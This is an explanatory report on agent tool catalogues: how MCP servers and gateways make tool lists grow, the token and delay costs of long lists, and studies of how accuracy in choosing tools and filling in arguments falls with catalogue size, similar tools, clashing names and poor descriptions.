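# Tool-selection accuracy and the pressure to expand agent tool catalogues

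## What is a tool catalogue, and how does it reach hundreds of entries?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to take actions toward a goal. The model itself produces only text, so to look up a customer or change a setting, it writes a request for other software to carry out. It can request only the operations that a developer has made available, and each of these is called a tool. A tool has a name and takes arguments, which are the details of the particular job, such as the customer's number. An agent's tool catalogue is the set of all the tools it can call.

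A developer can read through a catalogue of five or ten tools in a few minutes and write software that inspects every request before it runs. Large companies now connect their agents to hundreds or thousands of tools. A list that long fills the model's limited working space, slows each step and makes a wrong choice more likely. Some developers replace many narrow tools with one broad tool, such as one that runs whatever code the model writes, but they may then be unable to inspect requests one at a time. Others keep the narrow tools and search the catalogue at each step, showing the model only a few good matches. The tradeoffs of each approach depend on how a single tool call works.

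### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose an agent manages a company's internet domain records. The domain name system, or DNS, translates names such as shop.example.com into the numerical addresses of machines. A company keeps its translations as records and groups them into zones that it can manage separately. This company has two zones, example.com, which its customers rely on, and test.example.com, which its engineers use for testing. The agent has three tools: `list_dns_records` reads the records in a zone, `create_dns_record` adds one, and `delete_dns_record` removes one.

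The model knows each tool only through a tool definition, which consists of the name, a description in plain language and a schema, a formal statement of the arguments and the values they may take. In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, the definition of the third tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "delete_dns_record",
  "description": "Permanently deletes one DNS record from a zone.",
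  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "zone": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["example.com", "test.example.com"],
        "description": "The zone that holds the record"
      },
      "name": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The record's name within the zone, e.g. shop"
      },
      "record_type": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["A", "AAAA", "CNAME", "MX", "TXT"],
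        "description": "The kind of record to delete"
      }
    },
    "required": ["zone", "name", "record_type"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The `enum` keyword limits the model to a fixed list of two zones and five record types, while the record's name is free text. The `additionalProperties` line rules out any argument not in the schema. With `strict` set to true, OpenAI forces the model's output to match the schema instead of relying on the model to follow it.

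Now suppose an engineer asks the agent to delete the old-shop record from the test zone. The application sends the model this message and all three tool definitions. Both go into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Providers count that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and charge by the token. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, the block of standing instructions, where they use up window space and are billed as input. The definitions in the model's context window at a given step are its visible list. Here the visible list and the catalogue are the same three tools, but in a large system they can differ.

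The model replies with a structured request containing the tool name `delete_dns_record` and the arguments `test.example.com`, `old-shop` and `A`. No record has changed yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model only emits requests, and the developer's code or the provider's servers run them. The application reads the arguments, deletes the record and sends the conversation back to the model with the result added. The model then requests another tool or writes its final answer, and the application repeats the loop until the model stops requesting tools.

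A careful agent would list the zone's records before deleting one. This takes two calls and three passes through the model, and each pass includes the tool definitions.

### What a finite list gives a checker

The three domain tools form an enumerated action space, meaning a finite list of permitted operations, each with typed arguments. Every request names one operation and fills in known fields, so a short program, called a checker, can assess it before it runs. If the company's rule is "delete only in the test zone", the checker rejects any `delete_dns_record` request whose zone is not `test.example.com`. It does not have to interpret the engineer's message or work out why the model made the request. No other tool deletes anything, so the rule covers every deletion the agent could ask for, provided that `create_dns_record` cannot overwrite an existing record, which a developer would have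 to look up.

A developer can also build the rule into the tool's definition. If the developer removes `example.com` from the list of zones in `delete_dns_record`, strict mode prevents the model from writing the forbidden call. OpenAI recommends designing schemas this way, so that they cannot represent invalid states.

The checker cannot tell whether a permitted call is the right one. The engineer asked for old-shop, but if the model fills in `shop`, the checker still lets the call through, because the zone and type are correct and the name is a valid string. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a similar case, a tool for opening support tickets. The tool's schema requires the due date to be a string but does not specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", and it does not connect the ticket's priority with the level of escalation.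 Anthropic lists wrong tools and wrong arguments as the most common failures.

More rules would catch some of these errors. For example, the company could have the checker block the deletion of any record that still receives traffic. But no rule about form can determine which record the engineer meant, and the check also depends on the code behind `delete_dns_record` doing what the name suggests. Enumeration limits the damage because no mistake by the model can remove records from the customers' zone.

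### How separate lists become one

The domain agent's developer wrote all three of its tools, but most agents also use tools that other people wrote. Each connection between an application and a tool used to need its own adapter, so M applications and N tools required roughly M × N adapters. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, which describes a system at Alibaba Cloud, that a shared standard cuts this work to M + N. The industry settled on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024.

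MCP has three roles. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or far away. The host creates one client for each server to handle the traffic between them. Two messages do most of the work: `tools/list` fetches a server's definitions, and `tools/call` runs one tool with the given arguments. The host sends the first message to every server and joins the answers. In the sample code of the Model Context Protocol documentation this is a loop of a few lines that adds each server's tools to the end of a single array, which the host then registers with the conversation. (If two servers both offer a tool named `search`, the host has to rename one of them.)

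A catalogue can grow long without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the domain agent also needs to read change requests on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and report to a Slack channel. Anthropic counts 35 tools in the GitHub server and 11 in the Slack server, so connecting both takes the agent from 3 tools to 49, most of which have nothing to do with its job. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices*, the simplest hosts then pass every tool definition to the model at the start of each conversation.

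The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to return a shorter tool list to a caller with fewer rights, so a trainee's credentials might return only `list_dns_records`. Servers must validate their inputs, and the specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that the application show the arguments before sending them. This recommendation is easier to follow with narrow tools, because anyone who knows the company's domains can quickly judge a call such as "delete, test.example.com, old-shop, A".

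A company with many tool servers usually puts a gateway in front of them, a service that lets the agent connect once and passes each call on to the right server. The gateway also identifies the user, supplies the credentials that each server expects and applies the company's permissions. Alibaba Cloud's gateway, for instance, controls which tools a user can discover and which the user can call. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway*, by Saha, Wang and Manoharan (2026) at the payments company PayPal, describes a gateway that puts more than 2,000 tools behind a single endpoint and keeps a log for audits.

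The gateway is an obvious place for a checker because every call passes through it. The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) makes checking easier. Each request now carries the tool's name in an HTTP header, one of the labelled lines that precede the body of a web request. A server's author can also mark an argument so that the client copies it into a header. If the author of the domain server marks `zone`, the gateway can enforce "delete only in the test zone" by reading two headers, without opening the body.

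### Where the hundreds come from

Most individual servers are small. For Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a study from September 2025, researchers launched and inspected 1,470 servers from two public registries, and the majority had four tools or fewer. The exceptions are large: one server had 256 tools, the next ten had more than 100 each, and GitHub's had 91 (with smaller subsets at other addresses). For an ordinary user, then, the catalogue grows mainly because servers add up. Anthropic works through a plausible set of five:

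| Server | Purpose | Tools | Tokens of definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | code hosting | 35 | about 26,000 |
| Slack | messaging | 11 | about 21,000 |
| Sentry | error tracking | 5 | about 3,000 |
| Grafana | dashboards | 5 | about 3,000 |
| Splunk | log search | 2 | about 2,000 |
| Total | | 58 | about 55,000 |

The number of tools is only a rough guide to how many tokens their definitions take up. Slack's 11 definitions take up nearly as much room as GitHub's 35 because they average about 1,900 tokens each, compared with about 740 for GitHub's. A sixth server, for the project tracker Jira, would add another 17,000 tokens, and inside Anthropic the definitions had reached 134,000 tokens before anyone trimmed them. Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

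Inside a company, a shared server can grow just as fast. Billy Hickman and Lilia Abaibourova of the streaming service Prime Video described how this happened to them in a 2026 conference talk, which the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) wrote up as *100 Tools Down to 3*. They started with the sensible idea of giving agents the same tools that the engineers have. More and more teams added tools to one server until it held hundreds, and agents that loaded them all began to choose unreliably. Every team had a good reason to add its tool, but each addition made the list longer for every agent on the server, including those that would never use the tool, and the team that added it was affected very little.

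The largest catalogues come from automatic conversion. Most business software has a programming interface, often with a machine-readable description in a format called OpenAPI, and a program can turn that description into tool definitions. Alibaba Cloud's gateway compiles each operation into one tool, on the reasoning that narrow tools leave less doubt about which to pick and how to fill it in. In one test it produced 1,334 tools in 2.75 seconds. Li and colleagues counted 23,284 operations across 319 Alibaba Cloud services, an average of 73 per service, and an agent that handles only the Security Center service needs 921 tools. Cloudflare, which also runs a large cloud platform, instead offers a server with just two tools. But one tool per operation is the natural choice for anyone who wants calls that a checker can read, and the catalogue then grows with the business.

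### Tokens, delay and errors

A large tool catalogue causes three problems. The definitions use up tokens, and the model takes longer to respond and makes more mistakes. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

Token use is the easiest effect of a large catalogue to measure. At PayPal, Saha and colleagues found that tool definitions took up 140,200 tokens at the start of every conversation, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token window. They describe this as the total for the full catalogue, which is hard to reconcile with their count of more than 2,000 tools because it would mean an average of 70 tokens per definition. Even the short domain example above would need more than that, and definitions from Anthropic's five servers average about 950. Perhaps the figure covers only the tools that a typical session loaded. Either way, it far exceeds the 1% to 5% of the window at which the Model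 Context Protocol guidance advises a host to stop loading every definition.

Li and colleagues measured how many of Alibaba Cloud's tools fit in the context window of each of six models. The last column shows the window size divided by that number.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Tools that fit | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,000,000 | 774 | 1,290 |
| Qwen-Plus | 1,000,000 | 627 | 1,590 |
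| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 270 | 1,480 |
| Qwen3-Max | 256,000 | 198 | 1,290 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 125 | 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 98 | 1,310 |

None of the six has room for the 921 Security Center tools, and an agent near its limit would have little space left for the conversation. Li and colleagues tested these models around the start of 2026, and the labs have released newer ones since (OpenAI's guide now uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples). Readers can estimate the limit for a newer model by dividing its window by 1,300 to 1,600. By the same arithmetic, the Security Center tools alone would need a window of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 million tokens. A larger window would fit more tools but would not remove the limit, since the provider has more than 23,000 operations in all.

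The tool definitions are also sent to the model again at every step. Li and colleagues priced a routine networking task for an agent with 60 tools, which took about ten rounds of tool selection. With Claude Opus 4.5, each round used about 93,000 tokens and the task cost about a dollar. The same task cost nine cents with GPT-5.2, which used only 27,100 tokens per round. Both prices include the savings from prompt caching, in which a provider stores its processing of repeated text for reuse. Under the July release of MCP, servers should return their tools in a fixed order, which helps caching by keeping the text unchanged. Caching lowers the bill, but Saha and colleagues note that it frees no space in the context window.

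The best figures on delay come from another experiment by Li and colleagues, which used requests typical of the gateway's real users. The agent, running on the model Qwen3-Plus, chose either from the top results of a tool search or from a full list of 372 tools.

| Definitions shown | Average tokens | Average time until the tool call |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21,220 | 6.2 seconds |
| 30 | 39,540 | 8.3 seconds |
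| 60 | 79,750 | 14.4 seconds |
| 372 | 505,860 | 55.7 seconds |

Token use rises almost exactly in proportion to the number of definitions. Time rises more slowly, with 25 times as many definitions taking about nine times as long, but each additional definition still adds between 0.13 and 0.2 seconds to every step of a task. Other models can be much slower. With Qwen3-Max, a single step took more than 100 seconds with 120 tools and more than 200 seconds with 180, so no single figure applies to all models. The search adds little by comparison, taking a median of 440 milliseconds at PayPal.

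The number of tokens a tool catalogue uses depends on little more than the text of its definitions. The error rate is harder to estimate because it also depends on the model, the task and how closely the other tools resemble the right one. OpenAI advises developers to keep fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn to improve accuracy, but calls this "just a soft suggestion" and tells them to test different numbers.

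## How far does accuracy fall as the catalogue grows?

Several groups have run the kind of test that OpenAI recommends, giving a model longer and longer tool lists and counting its mistakes. The accuracy losses they report range from about two percentage points to almost complete failure. Some of the spread comes from differences between models and between tools, and some from scoring, because the groups don't all define a correct answer the same way. Two of the figures in circulation are misreadings of the original tests.

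### What counts as a correct answer

Selection accuracy is the share of cases in which the model picks a correct tool. For the engineer who wants the old-shop record deleted from the test zone, that is `delete_dns_record`. Argument accuracy is the share in which the model fills in the arguments correctly, in this case the test zone, the name `old-shop` and the type `A`. A model that picks the right tool but enters the name as `shop` has made a correct selection but an incorrect call. Task success is the share of whole jobs that the agent finishes properly. This job might also involve listing the zone's records first and telling the engineer what happened.

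Many researchers merge the first two measures into one score, called AST accuracy after the abstract syntax tree, the structure software builds when it breaks code into its parts. A program splits the model's output into a tool name and a set of named values, then compares them with an answer key without running any tool. The call counts as correct only if the name matches, every required argument is present and every value is acceptable. On the same questions, AST accuracy can never be higher than selection accuracy, so a lower score in a study that reports AST accuracy does not necessarily mean a worse model.

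Task success can fall much faster than either, because a long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. The networking task that Li and colleagues priced took about ten rounds of tool selection. An agent that chose correctly in 95% of rounds and never recovered from a mistake would finish about 60% of such tasks, and one that chose correctly in 90% of rounds would finish about 35%. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so they should do better, but losing a few points of accuracy per round can still matter a good deal.

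Systems that search the catalogue before showing the model any tools can also fail earlier, when the search misses the right tool. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separates three questions: whether the system showed the model the right tool, whether the model chose it, and whether the call worked. Most tests of catalogue size always show the model the right tool, so they measure the model's choice independently of the quality of the search.

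### Early tests and two misread figures

The most quoted early figures come from *RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025), which reports two experiments. In the first, a stress test, Gan and Sun gave the model 20 web-search tasks and pools of between 1 and 11,100 MCP servers, with one server in each pool able to do the job. (Most later studies count tools rather than servers.) The model succeeded more than 90% of the time when the right server was in the first 30 positions. It failed occasionally between positions 31 and 70, and usually past about 100. Gan and Sun published these results as a coloured grid of successes and failures, without a percentage for each pool size.

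The far end of that grid is hard to interpret. According to the description of the test, the model saw every server's description at once. Even at 100 tokens each, 11,100 descriptions would take up 1.1 million tokens, more than the largest context window in the Alibaba Cloud comparison. Gan and Sun attribute the failures to falling "retrieval precision", which suggests that a search step had already narrowed the list. The test may therefore have measured the search step as much as the model. The number of servers is also puzzling, since Gan and Sun write that the registry they drew from held just over 4,400.

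Gan and Sun's second experiment compared three ways of choosing a server for web-search questions, all with Alibaba's qwen-max-0125. With every description in the prompt, the model picked the right server in 13.62% of trials. A keyword filter raised this to 18.20%, and a search that passed on only the best match raised it to 43.13%. Gan and Sun do not say how many servers were in the pool, but the unfiltered prompt averaged only 2,134 tokens. That leaves room for a few dozen short descriptions at most, so 13.62% cannot be the accuracy with thousands of servers. Something other than length probably caused such a low score on a prompt of a few pages. They also report 20 trials per method, which could only produce multiples of 5%, so the percentages must be averages of some kind that the paper does not explain.

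Gan and Sun's system scored 43% with search and 14% without it on the same test. Pilarinos (2026), in *MCP Tool Overload*, says that Gan and Sun measured accuracy "falling from 43% to under 14% as tool count grew", but neither score measures the effect of adding tools.

Some sources also cite a steeper fall, from 43% with 4 tools to 2% with 51. The 2% probably comes from *Benchmarking Single Agent Performance* (2025), a test by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. LangChain's text doesn't include the 43% or either tool count, and its 2% measures task success rather than tool-selection accuracy.

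LangChain tested an email assistant that its own staff use. The assistant had two tools for scheduling meetings and seven for customer support. The team then kept adding "domains", such as human resources or legal compliance, each with its own instructions and tools. AI helped to write these domains. To pass a task, the assistant had to make exactly the expected calls in the expected order, then send an email that a second model graded as acceptable. The team ran 30 calendar tasks three times each. With seven domains, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 2% of the 90 runs.

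Those calendar tasks needed only the two scheduling tools and one for sending email. The hard part was remembering rules about who could meet whom and when. Every new domain added rules as well as tools, so the fall from 43% to 2% can't be used to measure the effect of catalogue size. Other models did not show the same fall. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, started at 71% and stayed roughly level, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% even with the calendar domain alone because it never sent the final email. In LangChain's customer-support tests, tasks that needed three or more calls had a steeper early fall than shorter ones as the team added domains, which would be expected because each extra call is another chance to make an error.

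In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research ran a better-controlled experiment. They took 858 questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test that supplies a few tool definitions and an answer key with each question. They added randomly chosen tools from the rest of the leaderboard to each question's own tools until the definitions filled 8,192 tokens, then repeated this at four greater lengths, up to 120,000 tokens. The five lists held an average of 49, 102, 207, 417 and 741 tools. They also varied the right tool's position in the list, and they scored AST accuracy. To save money, they ran GPT-4o on only three of the lengths and three of the positions.

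The table gives each model's highest and lowest scores on the Simple set, in which each question has one correct function. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

| Model | Highest AST accuracy | Lowest AST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 76% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 45% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 22% |
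| BitAgent-8B | 92% | 12% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 81% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92% | 2% |
| Mistral Large | 94% | 0% |

All nine models could do the task under good conditions, but eight lost about half or more of their accuracy under bad ones. Accuracy clearly fell with the two longest lists, which had 417 and 741 tools. When they failed, most models mainly formatted calls badly or called the wrong function, while Mistral Large became wordy and made up function names. The exact minimums are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree in places. One puts QwQ-32B's lowest score at 45%, while another shows it falling to 14% with the longest list. Either way, GPT-4o was the only model that remained fairly reliable throughout.

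### Results from 2026

Li and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen3.6-plus, on tools from ToolBench, a public collection of programming interfaces. They were mainly studying search, but for comparison they also ran the model with every tool in the visible list. It picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640, so its error rate nearly tripled. On average, accuracy fell by between two and three percentage points each time the list doubled. They could not extend the same test as far as they wanted with Alibaba Cloud's own tools, because the full list of 752 did not fit in the model's context window.

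The share of cases in which a model made no call at all also rose, from 8% to 19%, when it had more tools to choose from. This failure would be fairly harmless for the domain agent, because it would delete nothing and the engineer would soon see that the record was still there.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) at PricewaterhouseCoopers report the smallest loss, in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. They tested 14 models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between November 2024 and July 2026. Most of the paper is about whether models should call tools by writing code, but one experiment also covers ordinary structured calls. It ran 31 questions from a recent version of the Berkeley leaderboard twice each, first with only the tools the question required, then with tools from unrelated fields added to bring the list to 128 definitions. An answer counted as correct only if it included every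 required call with the right arguments.

With 31 questions, each answer is worth 3.2 percentage points, so the raw counts are easier to judge than percentages:

| Model | Correct with needed tools only (of 31) | Correct with 128 tools (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 28 |
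| GPT-4o | 30 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 25 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 26 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20 | 22 |
| All 14 models (of 434) | 363 | 353 |

Ten models did worse with the padded list and four did better. The average loss of 2.3 points is about ten answers out of 434, which chance could produce. Patel and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from a single model's result. Still, their test is large enough to rule out a collapse in accuracy. If the padding had hurt these models as badly as the longest lists hurt the open models at IBM, hundreds of answers would have changed from right to wrong.

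In the first column, where the list held nothing irrelevant, the models got 71 answers wrong, so most of those errors must have been wrong arguments or missing calls. Padding the list added a net ten errors. For a developer using one of these models with about a hundred unrelated tools, clearer argument descriptions might well prevent more mistakes than a shorter list would.

Small models have more trouble than larger ones with a big catalogue. In *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*, Caldeira (2026) tested small language models, which a company can run on its own machines, and some larger ones for comparison. Caldeira pooled every function from one part of the Berkeley leaderboard into a single list of 443 tools, about 60,000 tokens long, and gave each model the whole list with each of 200 questions. Llama 3.2 3B named the right tool for 2.5% of the questions, Llama 3.1 8B for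 6%, Qwen2.5 7B for 40% and Llama 3.3 70B for 79%.

With the long list, the two small Llama models usually produced no valid call, whereas Qwen2.5 7B's failures were mostly calls to the wrong function. All four models had the basic skill. When Caldeira used a search to cut the list to ten tools, they named the right one between 84.5% and 92% of the time, even though the search could sometimes leave it out. So the long list lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by at least 86 percentage points and the 70B model's by at least 12. The scores come from Caldeira's own version of the test, which gave the model one chance to make a call and ran no tools, and they are not comparable with the official leaderboard.

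### Why the results differ

Accuracy varies most with the choice of model. Llama 3.1 8B did badly in both experiments with hundreds of tools. It scored 6% for tool names in Caldeira's test. In the test by Kate and colleagues, it scored between 9% and 17% on the Simple questions at the longest list length, depending on the right tool's position. The two teams used different software and got similar results, so the sharp drop in small models' accuracy on long lists looks real.

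The evidence that newer models do better is mixed. GPT-4o, in a version from November 2024, was the oldest of the 14 models that Patel and colleagues tested. It had the highest score with the short list, and only one model beat it with the long one. The GPT-5.6 models, from 2026, did no better. Thirty-one questions are too few to rank the models reliably, but if models had become much more resistant to padding in that year and a half, the results should have shown some sign of it. Perhaps 128 unrelated tools were already too easy for a large model in 2024, and a harder test might separate the generations. None of these experiments covers a model released after July 2026 or gives a model from that month more than 128 tools.

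The number of tools also matters. The best evidence comes from GPT-4o, because two teams tested the same version on questions from the same leaderboard with similar scoring. When Patel and colleagues padded the list to 128 tools, the model gave two fewer correct answers out of 31, a drop of about 6 points. Kate and colleagues used up to 741 tools and also varied the position of the right one, and the model's score fell by as much as 18 points on the Simple questions. The two designs differ, but the results fit a gradual decline.

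However, catalogues with the same number of tools can differ greatly in length. Definitions averaged about 160 tokens in the IBM test and about 135 in Caldeira's, while Alibaba Cloud's take up 1,300 to 1,600 each. All 741 IBM definitions together are shorter than 100 of Alibaba Cloud's. An agent with a hundred real cloud tools therefore reads more text at each step than any model in either leaderboard test, so the accuracy those tests report for 100 tools is probably too high for such an agent.

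Accuracy also depends on which other tools are on the list, since a near-duplicate is easier to pick by mistake than an unrelated tool. Patel and colleagues deliberately chose padding from unrelated fields, and Kate and colleagues drew theirs at random. The tools in real catalogues are often more alike. When Li and colleagues gave a model the 15 closest matches from 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools, and the right tool was among them, the model picked it 82.9% of the time, nearly ten points below the result for a list of 15 on ToolBench. Some of that gap may come from differences in the questions. Even so, a result with random or unrelated padding is best read as a lower limit on how much accuracy a company should expect to lose with an equally long list of its own overlapping tools.

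The scoring method can affect results more than any of these factors. GPT-4o answered 28 of 31 questions correctly with 128 tools in view, yet it passed only about 2 of 90 runs of LangChain's calendar tasks with seven domains. The first test required the right calls with the right arguments. The second also required the agent to follow pages of rules, make no unnecessary calls and write an acceptable email. Both results are useful to someone who wants to deploy an email assistant, but only the first is strong evidence about tool lists. Selection accuracy has the opposite problem, because it leaves out argument errors. Caldeira reports that a shorter list greatly improves the choice of tool but hardly improves the arguments. A team that tracks only the overall success rate could shorten its list, see little improvement and wrongly conclude that the length had never been a problem.

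### Is there a limit at 30 to 50 tools?

Anthropic says in its guide to tool search that selection accuracy degrades with more than 30 to 50 tools loaded at once, but it gives no data for the figure. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20.

Gan and Sun's stress test fits the guideline best. Nearly all trials succeeded up to position 30, results were inconsistent from there to 70, and few trials succeeded after 100. But Gan and Sun counted servers, not tools, and a search step may have affected the results.

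The better-documented experiments show no sudden drop in accuracy near 50 tools. In the IBM test, the shortest list already had 49 tools, and the clear drop came at 417. Padding the list to 128 tools lowered accuracy by about two points on average for the 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Li and colleagues come closest to testing the guideline, because they varied the number of visible tools from 5 to 50, all drawn from the same 3,616 cloud tools. When the right tool was in view, the model picked it 87.6% of the time with 5 tools visible, 82.9% with 15 and 81.0% with 50.

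Part of the initial decline comes from a change in which questions were counted. With only five search results, the right tool was missing for 13.6% of the questions, and Li and colleagues left those out of the 87.6% figure. These were presumably the harder questions, and most of them were included once the list grew to 15. The set of questions hardly changed between 15 and 50 results, so that comparison is fair. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points over that range, which is a real loss but no reason to treat 50 as a boundary.

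Even a list of fewer than 30 tools can evidently confuse a model if it contains the wrong ones. Repantis and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either a fixed list of five tools or a list whose length varied with the question and was usually shorter. The model chose correctly 87.1% of the time with the fixed list and 93.1% with the variable list. The gap was wider for questions where the search had found the right tool but had not ranked it first, with 60.9% correct using the fixed list and 76.8% using the variable list.

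The guideline makes more sense as a rough budget than as a threshold, and even then the number of tools is a poor measure because definitions vary so much in length. Anthropic estimates that 50 tools use 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, but 50 of Alibaba Cloud's would use 65,000 to 80,000. The domain agent from earlier has 49 tools once its developer connects GitHub and Slack, which is just within the guideline and about as many as the shortest list in the IBM test. But the IBM list took up about 8,000 tokens, while the GitHub and Slack definitions alone take up about 47,000. That is not far from the 60,000 at which Llama 3.1 8B nearly stopped making valid calls. If the length of the text is what lowers accuracy, this agent might rarely work on a small model even though it stays within the recommended number of tools.

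## Why do models choose the wrong tool or fill it in wrongly?

A longer tool list gives a model more text to read and more chances to confuse one tool with another, and tests of catalogue size rarely separate these effects. Several teams have instead kept the list short and varied one thing, such as how similar the tools are or what information their descriptions contain. They found that a model can make frequent mistakes with only five tools.

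### Similar tools

A distractor is a tool on the visible list that is wrong for the current step. In *Mem2ActBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether distractors resemble the right tool. Their benchmark has 400 tasks in which a user leaves out details from earlier conversations, for example by asking the agent to "book that flight". The agent has to choose a tool and recover the details from its memory. For this test, the team gave the model one, two or five tools, and either drew the distractors at random from the tool library or picked those closest in meaning to the right tool.

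| Tools on the list | Selection accuracy, random distractors | Selection accuracy, similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 69.75% |

Adding four random distractors lowered accuracy by one point, while adding four similar ones lowered it by nearly 25 points, or 99 of the 400 tasks. Just one similar distractor lowered accuracy to 78%. In the ToolBench test by Li and colleagues, the much newer Qwen3.6-plus did that badly only when its list reached 640 tools.

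Shen and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024, and newer models may be better at telling such tools apart. The answer key also lists only one correct tool per task, so a harmless choice of a distractor that could do the same job counts as an error. But the team was mainly interested in pairs such as searching and booking, where a mix-up would matter to the user.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied similarity in finer steps in *TOOLMATH*. They turned worked solutions to mathematics problems into about 12,000 small Python tools. Each problem comes with the tools that solve it, to which they added 5 to 50 distractors at five levels of similarity. At the lowest level, the distractors came from a different branch of mathematics, and at the highest, their descriptions shared keywords with the right tools.

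Choi and colleagues conclude that the number of dependent steps is the main source of difficulty and that similar distractors make long problems even harder. Their results give mixed support to the second conclusion. They took the questions each model answered correctly when shown only the right tools, then measured the share it still answered correctly after they added distractors. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was about 90% at every level of similarity. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 94% at the lowest level to 87% at the highest, and for Llama 3 8B, it rose from 66% to 73%.

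Similarity probably did so much more harm in Mem2ActBench because of how the benchmarks are scored. ToolMATH scores the final answer, so a model that picks the wrong tool may still reach it by another route or by doing the calculation itself. When Choi and colleagues removed all the right tools and left the distractors, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell only from 57.9% to 49.8%. The agent that manages domain records has no such alternative, because deleting a record requires a tool call.

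The same problem affects the results for the strongest models tested. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored about 98% or 99% with five distractors from the same branch of mathematics. But GPT-5 called a tool on only 5% of the questions, so its score is weak evidence of how well it chooses between tools. Claude's result is better evidence, because Claude used tools on 68% of the questions and answered 96.5% of those correctly.

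### Clashing names

Real catalogues contain many tools that are easy to confuse. Microsoft surveyed 1,470 servers and found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The most common name was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers, followed by `get_user` and `execute_query` on 11 each. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) studied 10,831 servers and found repeated tool names in 73% of them.

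Giving a model two tools with the same name usually causes an immediate error. Easterbrook and Payne explain in *Tool-space Interference*, a talk about the Microsoft survey, that model providers reject such requests. Many client programs therefore put the server's name in front of the tool's name, which makes the request valid but may not make the choice any easier. The survey also found tools named `web_search`, `search_web`, `websearch` and `google_search`. A model that has all four must work out from their descriptions whether the differences matter.

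Confusing two tools with similar names can matter a lot. Anthropic gives the example of `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, where a wrong choice could send a private message to a whole team.

Tools can also interfere with each other even when their names are very different. Microsoft's agent system, Magentic-One, can browse the web and run commands in a terminal. If a developer adds the GitHub server, the system has three ways to do many coding jobs. But switching to a different branch of the code in the browser doesn't switch it in the terminal, so an agent that moves between them may edit the wrong version of a file, even if every tool it chose was reasonable. A test that scores one call at a time would miss this failure.

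### Poor descriptions

Models can't see a tool's code, so its description strongly influences whether they use it. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some edits to a description can greatly increase how often models choose the tool. Wang and colleagues compared servers that did the same job but had different descriptions. The server that met the team's writing standard received 72% of the selections, compared with the 20% it would have received in an even split. Its underlying service was no better, so a company shouldn't take frequent use as a sign that a tool works well.

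The most thorough study of description quality is *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* by Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026). They collected 856 tools from 103 servers and had three language models score each description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including whether it stated the tool's purpose, its limits and the meaning of its arguments. They counted an average below 3 on any quality as a defect, and 97.1% of the tools had at least one. Servers from official organisations did no better than those from volunteers.

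The 97.1% figure is high partly because the descriptions are carelessly written and partly because the standard is demanding. A description counts as defective if it has no examples, although Hasan and colleagues later found no significant loss of performance when they left examples out. A more telling figure is the 56% of tools whose descriptions don't make their purpose clear. The full description of one PayPal tool, `create_invoice`, is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

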